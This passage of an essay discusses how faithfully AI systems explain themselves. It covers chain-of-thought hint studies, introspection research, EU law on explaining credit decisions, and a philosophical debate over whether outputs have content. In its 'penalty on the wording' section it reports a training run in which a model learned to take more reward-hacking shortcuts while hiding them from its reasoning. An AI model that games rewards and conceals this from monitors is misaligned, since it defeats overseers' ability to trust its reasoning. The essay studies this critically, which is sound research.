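In 2025, Chen and colleagues obtained exactly this score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later used the same six types of hint to test 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs.

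| Model or type of hint | Study | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | Young | 89.9% |
| Consistency hints, all 12 models | Young | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy hints, all 12 models | Young | 53.9% |

Sycophancy hints give someone else's opinion about the answer. Training method and model family predicted the scores better than model size did, so size alone doesn't explain low scores.

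These percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but disagreement of this size between methods can't account for a range from 40 to 90 per cent.

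A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer gets a much less faithful explanation.

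Young also describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. This may be because the model can justify the right answer by solving the puzzle, so its reasoning looks complete without the hint. If so, the written reasoning is again better evidence of what supports the answer than of what produced it.

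### A penalty on the wording

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalized reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model, but the result is a reason for caution about trying to make written reasoning more honest by training it directly.

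The model took 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was getting better.

In a comparable run where the training signal could no longer depend on the reasoning, the wording stayed about the same, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the text caused the change. This was one small run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But the mechanism isn't surprising, since a model can avoid a penalty on what it writes either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it.

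### Reports of internal states

A model might also be able to report on its internal states directly, without a written record of how it reached them. Testing this requires knowing what state the model is in, so Jack Lindsey added a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the model could sensibly describe the concept in at least some trials. When the concept was text in capital letters, for instance, the model described something "overly intense" and "high-volume".

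A correct answer isn't enough to show that the model is reporting on itself. If researchers add the concept of bread, the model may simply become more likely to write "bread", whatever the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria that Lindsey proposed to rule out such cases:

- The report has to be accurate.
- It has to depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report.
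- This influence has to stay inside the model, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has to represent the state *as* one of its states, instead of just turning it into words.

Lindsey's study changed only the model's hidden activations, keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed accordingly. This supports the second criterion fairly directly. Lindsey also argues that the model processes information about its state before answering, as the fourth criterion requires. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a similar standard but considers it too strong to conclude, as Lindsey does, that models can track changes to their internal states.

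*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports mostly negative results from experiments that added a state associated with pain to language models. The state changed how a model behaved, and researchers could still detect it in the activations where the model was forming its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without such training, however, asking the model about the state produced no more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Since the information was available, missing information can't explain the lack of reports.

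Other evidence is also mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

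Training may be able to produce accurate self-reports, but they don't seem to come automatically with the behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes training models to have certain preferences and then asking about those preferences in a separate conversation. Faithful reports appeared much later in training than the behaviour. The researchers also compared the internal components that contributed to the report with those that contributed to the behaviour. A large overlap is evidence that the two have a common cause. The test is only a proof of concept, but it addresses the problem in the 36 + 59 example, where the model could have given the same explanation, learned from textbooks, however it had done the sum.

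### What the law requires

If Lucie lives in the European Union, its data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about her. According to Mondaq, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that even calculating a credit score is such a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. An agency that produces a score therefore can't avoid the rule by saying that the bank made the decision.

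In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good, which makes the refusal harder to understand. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but CK had to go back to court to enforce that decision.

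An expert appointed by the second Austrian court recommended giving CK the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. Dun & Bradstreet should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The EU court put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. An algorithm alone isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which will weigh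 the competing interests.

Because of the word "actually", the bank has to give Lucie a faithful explanation. Suppose it asked a chatbot to write her a letter defending the score, and the letter cited her low income. That might be a good justification, but it wouldn't meet this standard if SmartCredit had relied on her late payments instead.

The court objected that a bare algorithm is not intelligible, and this clearly applies to SmartCredit, which has 150,000 connections. A short formula would be easier to follow, but CK would still need to know what its variables measured. The Austrian expert's list would have told her, because it paired the formula with CK's data. A list of the same kind for Lucie would contain about 100,000 inputs.

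### What would have changed the result

The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "With a higher income, you would have been accepted." The bank can find one by changing an input and running the network again, without understanding any of the steps between input and output. Cappelen and Dever's first conclusion therefore holds for counterfactual explanations too.

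Suppose the bank rejects anyone to whom the two-input loan classifier gives at least a 50 per cent chance of default, which happens when the sum is zero or more. The applicant with inputs of 1 for missed payments and 0.5 for income got 0.6. To be accepted with the same missed payments, she would have needed an income *b* such that

1.2 × 1 − 0.8*b* − 0.2 < 0, and so *b* > 1.25.

With the same income, she would instead have needed missed payments *a* such that

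1.2*a* − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 < 0, and so *a* < 0.5.

Both explanations are true, and so are many others that change both inputs a little. The bank has to choose which to give her, and it could choose the one that embarrasses it least. Changing a single input also doesn't always reveal what mattered. If a bank rejects everyone with a very low income and everyone with two late payments, someone with both would still be rejected if only one of these changed. It would be wrong to conclude that neither contributed to the refusal.

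For Lucie, a counterfactual explanation would answer part of her third question. It could show that her score would have been 610 without the two late payments, and she could then point out that she never made those late payments. It would not explain what makes 550 an assessment of her credit. It also takes for granted what 550 means and what the bank's input data stand for.

Her practical motive for asking also needs care. The bank's calculation changes one number and keeps the rest fixed, but if Lucie took a better-paid job, her spending and address might change too. And if she learned that following fewer fans of French film would raise her score, she could unfollow them without becoming any more likely to repay a loan.

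Counterfactuals about the input also don't show which consideration the network used. "If you had been ten years older, you would have been accepted" might be true because SmartCredit penalises youth, or because it treats youth as a sign of late payments. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably have answered 96 if the second number had been 60, whether it carried the 1 or used the two paths. To test which method it used, researchers could replace the feature for "the sum is near 92" with one for "near 82" and leave the last-digit path unchanged. If the model used the two paths, it should answer 85.

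## Whether engineers can do without a theory of content

An engineer could run that experiment without any theory of what makes "the sum is near 92" the right label for a feature. If the model answers 85, the label has helped the engineer predict the model's behaviour, which may be all the engineer wants from it. Cappelen and Dever found that the people they talked to who build AI systems were friendly but sure that philosophy was, at best, "lunchtime entertainment". Alfred, the sceptical engineer in their book, is a caricature of this attitude. He wants programs that make fewer errors and is open to any mathematics that helps.

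Engineers can say in ordinary words what they want, for instance that cars shouldn't hit pedestrians. They can then measure how often cars hit pedestrians and change the program until it happens less. The word "pedestrian" has content in the engineers' specification, but this procedure doesn't require the program's own outputs to be about pedestrians.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

In 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google said in a talk that "machine learning has become alchemy". Alchemists invented medicines, dyes and ways of making glass, and Rahimi accepted that machine learning's methods worked too. But Rahimi complained that nobody understood why they worked, which might be fine for sharing photographs but not for health care. Yann LeCun of Facebook called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun replied that in the history of technology, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded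 the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

Cappelen and Dever agree with Rahimi and add that companies present their programs as telling us things, but have no theory that would justify this or show that the programs say nothing. This complaint differs from Rahimi's, because a team could know exactly what makes 550 an assessment of Lucie's credit and still not know why one training method works better than another.

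LeCun's examples show that engineers can start without a theory, but a theory may still help them later. Thermodynamics was developed after engines were already in use, and it let engineers calculate the most work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. A theory of content would have to do something comparable for Alfred, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

### Alfred's line of retreat

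In the dialogue, Alfred first says that it is loose talk to claim that 550 *means* a high risk of default. He thinks the number is the result of a long calculation, and that the bank should take it into account only because the software is reliable. The philosopher replies that a doctor removed a mole because a program called SkinVision said it was probably malignant, and that a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because a program called COMPAS said he was likely to reoffend. If the programs didn't say anything, the doctor and the judge seem to have had nothing to act on.

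Alfred replies that the doctor and the judge made the claims themselves and only phrased them sloppily. But SkinVision's printout read "Malignancy chance = 73%", and the doctor then said much the same, so Alfred has to explain why the two match. He points out that the designers added those words so that doctors wouldn't have to learn to read a graph. Perhaps, then, the programmer is speaking, as she is when her program prints "Hello World".

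Alfred's account gives the programmer too much power. Suppose she makes SkinVision print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of "Malignancy chance = 73%". On his account, SkinVision should now be legal software. Alfred objects that training made it a mole detector and that changing the label can't undo that. The objection is sensible, but it is also the start of a theory of content, quite close to the one Cappelen and Dever build for SmartCredit.

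The philosopher admits that the printed words seem to be about murder, because they belong to English no matter who prints them. A better example is a detector that uses no words and only blinks a red light at stop signs. If the programmer secretly decides that the light means "giraffe" but doesn't change the code, her decision doesn't turn the device into a giraffe detector, even a very bad one. This counts against the view that a programmer's intentions determine what an output means.

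Alfred next tries to avoid appealing to speakers. He says that a pocket calculator that shows 125 for 58 + 67 is a tool for getting at mathematical results, and as long as it works, it doesn't matter whether anyone intended to communicate. The philosopher suspects that "a tool for getting at mathematical results" is implicitly a claim about content. Alfred replies that a hammer is also a tool and has no content. That is true, but people use a calculator to find things out, and they don't use a hammer for that.

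His last and best position is that an output only has to get people to do the right thing. He is building a self-driving car, and for now one part of the program beeps when somebody is in the road. Later, that part will steer the car directly. In both cases, he cares only that the car swerves. For his purposes, drivers, doctors and judges are further parts of the machine.

The philosopher objects that passengers must still tell the car where to go, so its inputs still have content. Alfred hopes the car will one day consult their calendars instead. The philosopher then worries about a life in which devices push us to wherever we ought to be, and asks who decides where that is. These are fair worries about that future, but Alfred could accept them and still hold that the beep means nothing.

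A more direct difficulty is that the beep has only one right response, while the right response to "73%" depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and what a second test finds. The doctor may operate, take a sample or wait. SkinVision's designers can't list the right response to every combination, so the doctor has to work it out. She will go wrong if she takes 73% to be the chance of cancer when it is really the chance that a specialist would want a second look. Still, she may need to know only a fact about frequencies, that about 73 of every 100 moles with this printout turn out to be malignant. Alfred never says this in the dialogue, which ends with him agreeing to hear the philosopher out. Cappelen and Dever later admit that they wrote the ending to suit themselves and that they have not refuted him.

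### Evidence instead of content

They also concede that Alfred should have talked about evidence. On what they call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view, a blink of the red light is evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, and doesn't need to have "there is a stop sign" as its content.

This view can be made precise, because an engineer can calculate how a blink changes the chance of a stop sign without asking what the light means. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 photographs from a car's camera show a stop sign, and that the light blinks for 99 per cent of these and for 1 per cent of the others. It then blinks for 99 photographs with a sign and 99 without one. A blink therefore raises the chance of a stop sign from 1 to 50 per cent, and the absence of a blink lowers it to about 1 in 9,800.

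Cappelen and Dever ask what justifies calling the device a reliable detector of *stop signs*. The network responds to some enormously complicated property of the pixels, which they call S. It was trained on two piles of photographs, and most of the photographs in one pile had S while most in the other lacked it. Many properties could fit that description, so two networks trained on the same piles, with some randomness in their training, may sort new photographs differently. Cappelen and Dever conclude that S and stop signs may have gone together only by coincidence, so we have no reason to trust the light in new cases.

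This seems too strong. Every detector responds to something other than its target. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, and we trust it to warn us of fires because we have tested it. The engineer can test the network too. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 3,000 new photographs drawn at random from the roads where the car will drive. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. The engineer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower, without knowing what S is.

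### Altered stop signs

The result holds only for photographs like those in the test, and the photographs from the clinic that includes a ruler in every one would not meet that condition. Somebody may also break the condition on purpose. Cappelen and Dever cite work on adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations to an image that make a very successful network fail. A few pieces of coloured tape on the sign, a slightly different camera angle, or a layer of changed pixels that people can't see may be enough. People still recognise the sign, so S no longer coincides with being a stop sign.

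An engineer who thinks only in terms of evidence can still describe the damage. Suppose vandals tape half of the stop signs, and the light blinks for only 20 per cent of the taped ones. It now misses about 40 of the 100 signs, instead of one. When the light doesn't blink, the chance of a stop sign is now about 1 in 240, so not blinking is much weaker evidence than before that there is no stop sign.

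A real system's vulnerability depends on more than its classifier. A moving car photographs the same sign many times from different distances and may have a map to check, so an alteration that fools the classifier in one photograph may not fool the car. Training on altered images makes a network harder to fool, but mainly with the kinds of alteration it has trained on, and it often makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. When Cappelen and Dever published their book in 2021, researchers had no general defence for classifiers. An engineer therefore can't infer from good results on ordinary photographs that a vision system will withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

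Cappelen and Dever think that even the word "misclassification" presupposes content. If the network detects S, and a taped sign lacks S, then the network did what it always does. Alfred can reasonably reply that he set out to build a stop-sign detector, so it fails by his own standard when its light stays off at a stop sign, just as a smoke detector gives a false alarm when toast sets it off. Calling something an error requires a standard, and the specification can provide one even if the light means nothing.

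But Alfred is now relying on what he built the detector for, and according to some theories of function, that purpose gives an output its content. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a full theory of reliability will come very close to being a theory of content. According to Egan, philosophers widely expect an account of content for computational systems to assign definite contents and allow for misrepresentation. A theory that specifies what a detector is reliable about and when it is in error comes close to doing both.

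Evidence alone doesn't settle what a blink means. A blink is evidence of a stop sign, but also of a junction, a working camera and property S, and the frequencies don't determine which of these it is about. Evidence also can't explain error in a badly broken detector, whose blinks are evidence of nothing, though we may want to say that they are wrong about stop signs. Adding the detector's purpose solves both problems. The conjecture is therefore plausible for evidence and purpose together, and Alfred could accept it, since he has known the purpose all along.

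### Content as a gloss

Some philosophers and scientists have taken a position like Alfred's about the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Stephen Stich and Hartry Field accept that mental states have content but ask what psychologists gain by mentioning it. If the mind is a machine that manipulates symbols according to their form, describing the forms and the rules already explains each step. Alfred can't simply borrow this argument, because it assumes a machine that manipulates symbols. Stich concedes in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011) that the syntactic account doesn't fit comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks.

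Noam Chomsky made a related claim about theories of vision. He regards talk of a frog's "representation of" a fly as informal talk that helps to introduce a theory but has no place in the theory itself. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, agrees that such talk is informal but thinks it serves a real purpose. One of Egan's examples is a filter, described by the vision scientist David Marr, that computes how sharply the intensity of light changes from place to place on the retina. The filter would compute the same mathematical function if it were part of an ear. In our surroundings, sharp changes in light often mark the edges of objects, so computing the function helps an animal to see.

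According to Egan, a theory that gives the function, the algorithm and these facts about the surroundings already explains the animal's success. If scientists then say that a state of the filter represents an edge, they add what Egan calls an "intentional gloss". The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability they wanted to explain and lets them count some of the filter's responses as mistakes, such as a response to a shadow in poor light. Such a response is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing objects, because the filter still computes the same function.

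Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua whose states correlate with edges on Earth. An exact duplicate is on a planet where light behaves differently, and there the same states correlate with shadows. An author who wants one textbook for both planets has to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth want to know about edges, so the book sells badly there. For Egan, the best gloss on what the states represent therefore depends on the audience. The bank's and the factory's classifiers are another such pair. On Egan's view, an engineer who has the weights and knows which records they work on has the whole theory, and "default" and "breakdown" are glosses for the customers.

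Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we can't say whether a toad's neurons represent something worm-like or something nutritious, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. A realist will also ask why the mathematical description fits the system so well, and answer that the system has states with content. But Egan's facts about the surroundings seem to explain the fit too, at least for the filter, so this objection is weaker than the one about the toad.

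The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection based on units of measurement. If the visual system estimates that a wall is 5 metres away, the number depends on our choice of unit, and would be about 16.4 in feet. The person stops walking because of the distance, not the number used to express it. Engineers encounter the same issue when they rescale inputs, as they often do. If a bank records income in thousands of euros instead of euros and adjusts the weights to match, every applicant gets the same result as before. Describing the input as income captures what the two versions have in common, which isn't apparent from the raw numbers.

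Other critics say that Egan's position isn't stable. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that such views either misdescribe what scientists do or turn into ordinary realism or a denial that representations exist. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* adds that if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, we lose the main reason for positing them. This would trouble somebody who searches a network for representations, but a convenient label can still be very useful. A researcher who labels a neuron "late payments" rather than 13,483 can use the label to decide which applicants to test next.

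One might also object that the scientists Egan describes need content before they can begin, because they have to know that the filter is for seeing before they can pick out the relevant facts about light. Replying to a reader who raised this in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that scientists describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but denies that their explanation must then contain it. This is logically correct, but even if content is only a gloss, a bank needs that gloss when it writes to Lucie, because its customers ask about late payments, not weights. Egan says elsewhere that a theory which abandons everyday concepts must at some point "double back" and show that it has answered the everyday questions.

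### Whether any decision would change

Alfred could propose a test that keeps the data and the goals fixed, changes the theory of content, and checks whether a competent engineer would do anything differently. The test draws on the pragmatism of William James and John Dewey. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this tradition as treating two theories as equivalent in practice if they give the same predictions and interventions. The paper also warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy substitutes for what they want to know.

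In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton applies a similar test to theories of meaning for language models. Defenders of rival theories agree that people use a model's answers, draw conclusions from them and correct them. Leighton suggests starting there and adding a requirement, such as a speaker's intentions or a biological function, only if it "earns its keep" for the task at hand. Three ordinary engineering tasks show how useful a theory of content might be.

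Engineers often face label noise, which means mistakes in the labels of their training or test data. For example, the bank might choose between two networks using data on many applicants, including the 1,000 whom the assessors marked as high risk, 100 of whom were reliable renters.

| | Mistakes, going by the assessors' marks | Mistakes, going by who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Network that picks out all 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
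| Network that picks out only the 900 | 100 | 0 |

If Alfred judges the networks only by their error rate against the assessors' marks, he will choose the wrong one. He has to distinguish what the assessors marked from what they were supposed to mark. That distinction is about the content of their marks, but he can draw it without a theory of what gives marks their content. He needs to know that the bank wants to predict repayment, and he needs some records of who repaid. Philosophers may disagree about whether the first network's verdicts on renters are false or are true of a wider category, but an engineer who knows what the bank wants will reject that network either way.

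The second task is to handle drift, the change in a program's performance after people start using it. Suppose that of every 100 borrowers the bank's classifier scores at 0.20, 20 used to default and now 30 do. The economy may have got worse. If the old patterns no longer hold as a result, the engineers should retrain the classifier on recent cases. Or the bank may have started to count a loan as in default after 30 days instead of 90. Borrowers are then behaving as before, and converting the old outputs to a new scale may be enough.

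The engineers must find out which of these happened, and they can't tell from the higher error rate alone. In the second case, a philosopher could also ask whether 0.20 has become false or is still true of 90-day defaults. The engineers would convert the outputs either way. The answer matters more to an applicant who complains that last year's score was wrong, because the bank then has to say which definition it was based on. The bank could avoid most such disputes by writing the definition next to the score.

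A theory of content is more useful for the third task, validating a probe before relying on it. Suppose a team wants to use a truth probe to block a chatbot's false answers. If carrying information is enough for representation, high accuracy on new statements shows that the internal state the probe reads represents truth. Harding's conditions also require the chatbot to use that information. The team may not need this to block answers, since a state that reliably tracks truth would be useful even if the chatbot never used it. But nothing in the chatbot's training would preserve an unused state, so the next update might remove it without making the chatbot any worse. And if the team wants to correct answers by changing the state, it has to know that the chatbot uses it.

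An effect on the output may still not reveal what the state does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives the example of zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself contributed. The paper advises researchers to say beforehand what operation they think a component performs, which quantities should change when they interfere with it, and which should stay the same. It draws this lesson from neuroscience. This supports Alfred's position, since researchers evidently learned the lesson without consulting a theory of content.

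### What interpretability researchers have taken from philosophy

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that philosophers have more to contribute than Alfred allows. They point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in a network's activations and for a property of the input, such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is the vehicle and the property is the content. Distinguishing them lets researchers ask separately what a model represents and which of its parts represent it.

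Williams and colleagues also describe cases where philosophers' criticism changed later experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth probes failed on new kinds of statement, and that a state which carries information isn't a belief unless it guides what the system does. Williams and colleagues say these objections led Marks and Tegmark to collect new sets of statements and to test the effect of changing the activations.

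Their other main case is introspection. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model is trained on much text about systems like itself, so its reports could be accurate without any access to its own states. Long then worked with Binder and colleagues on their study of how well models predict their own behaviour. More recently, Lederman and Mahowald have distinguished noticing that something has changed one's state from knowing what the change was. They argue that Lindsey's experiments with added concepts show only that models can notice a change.

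Williams and colleagues reply to six objections they expect from sceptics. One is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They answer that some do, but that philosophers know distinctions others would have to reinvent, and have more time for such questions because they don't have to build anything. Sceptics may also ask for proof that philosophy has helped, and Williams and colleagues point to cases like these. But they also say that few interpretability papers engage with philosophy, which means that most of the field's progress has come without it.

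*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) agrees that the field needs "philosophical clarity" along with better techniques. It cites models for reform from psychology, where researchers responded to a run of false results by registering their plans in advance, collecting more data and correcting for the number of comparisons they made. It also reports growing resistance to the search for the one true algorithm inside a network, and a shift towards explanations useful for a particular purpose.

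The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the title of Williams and colleagues' paper. The ideas that changed experiments were distinctions, such as the one between carrying information and using it. Researchers could adopt these without deciding whether content depends on training, function or relations among words. Landau and Keren suggest when such distinctions are not enough. Engineers may call any useful pattern of activations a representation, but if they claim that it represents one thing and not another, they have to explain what fixes its content.

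A full theory can still lead to an experiment that nobody would otherwise have run. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which a system represents something when relations among its internal states mirror relations among things outside it. A team that applied this idea to SmartCredit might check whether its states for one, two and three late payments lie in that order, which a probe that only classifies states as "late" or "not late" would not reveal. If the order helps the team predict how Lucie's score changes when they move her state from two late payments to one, Alfred can use the result without relying on the theory.
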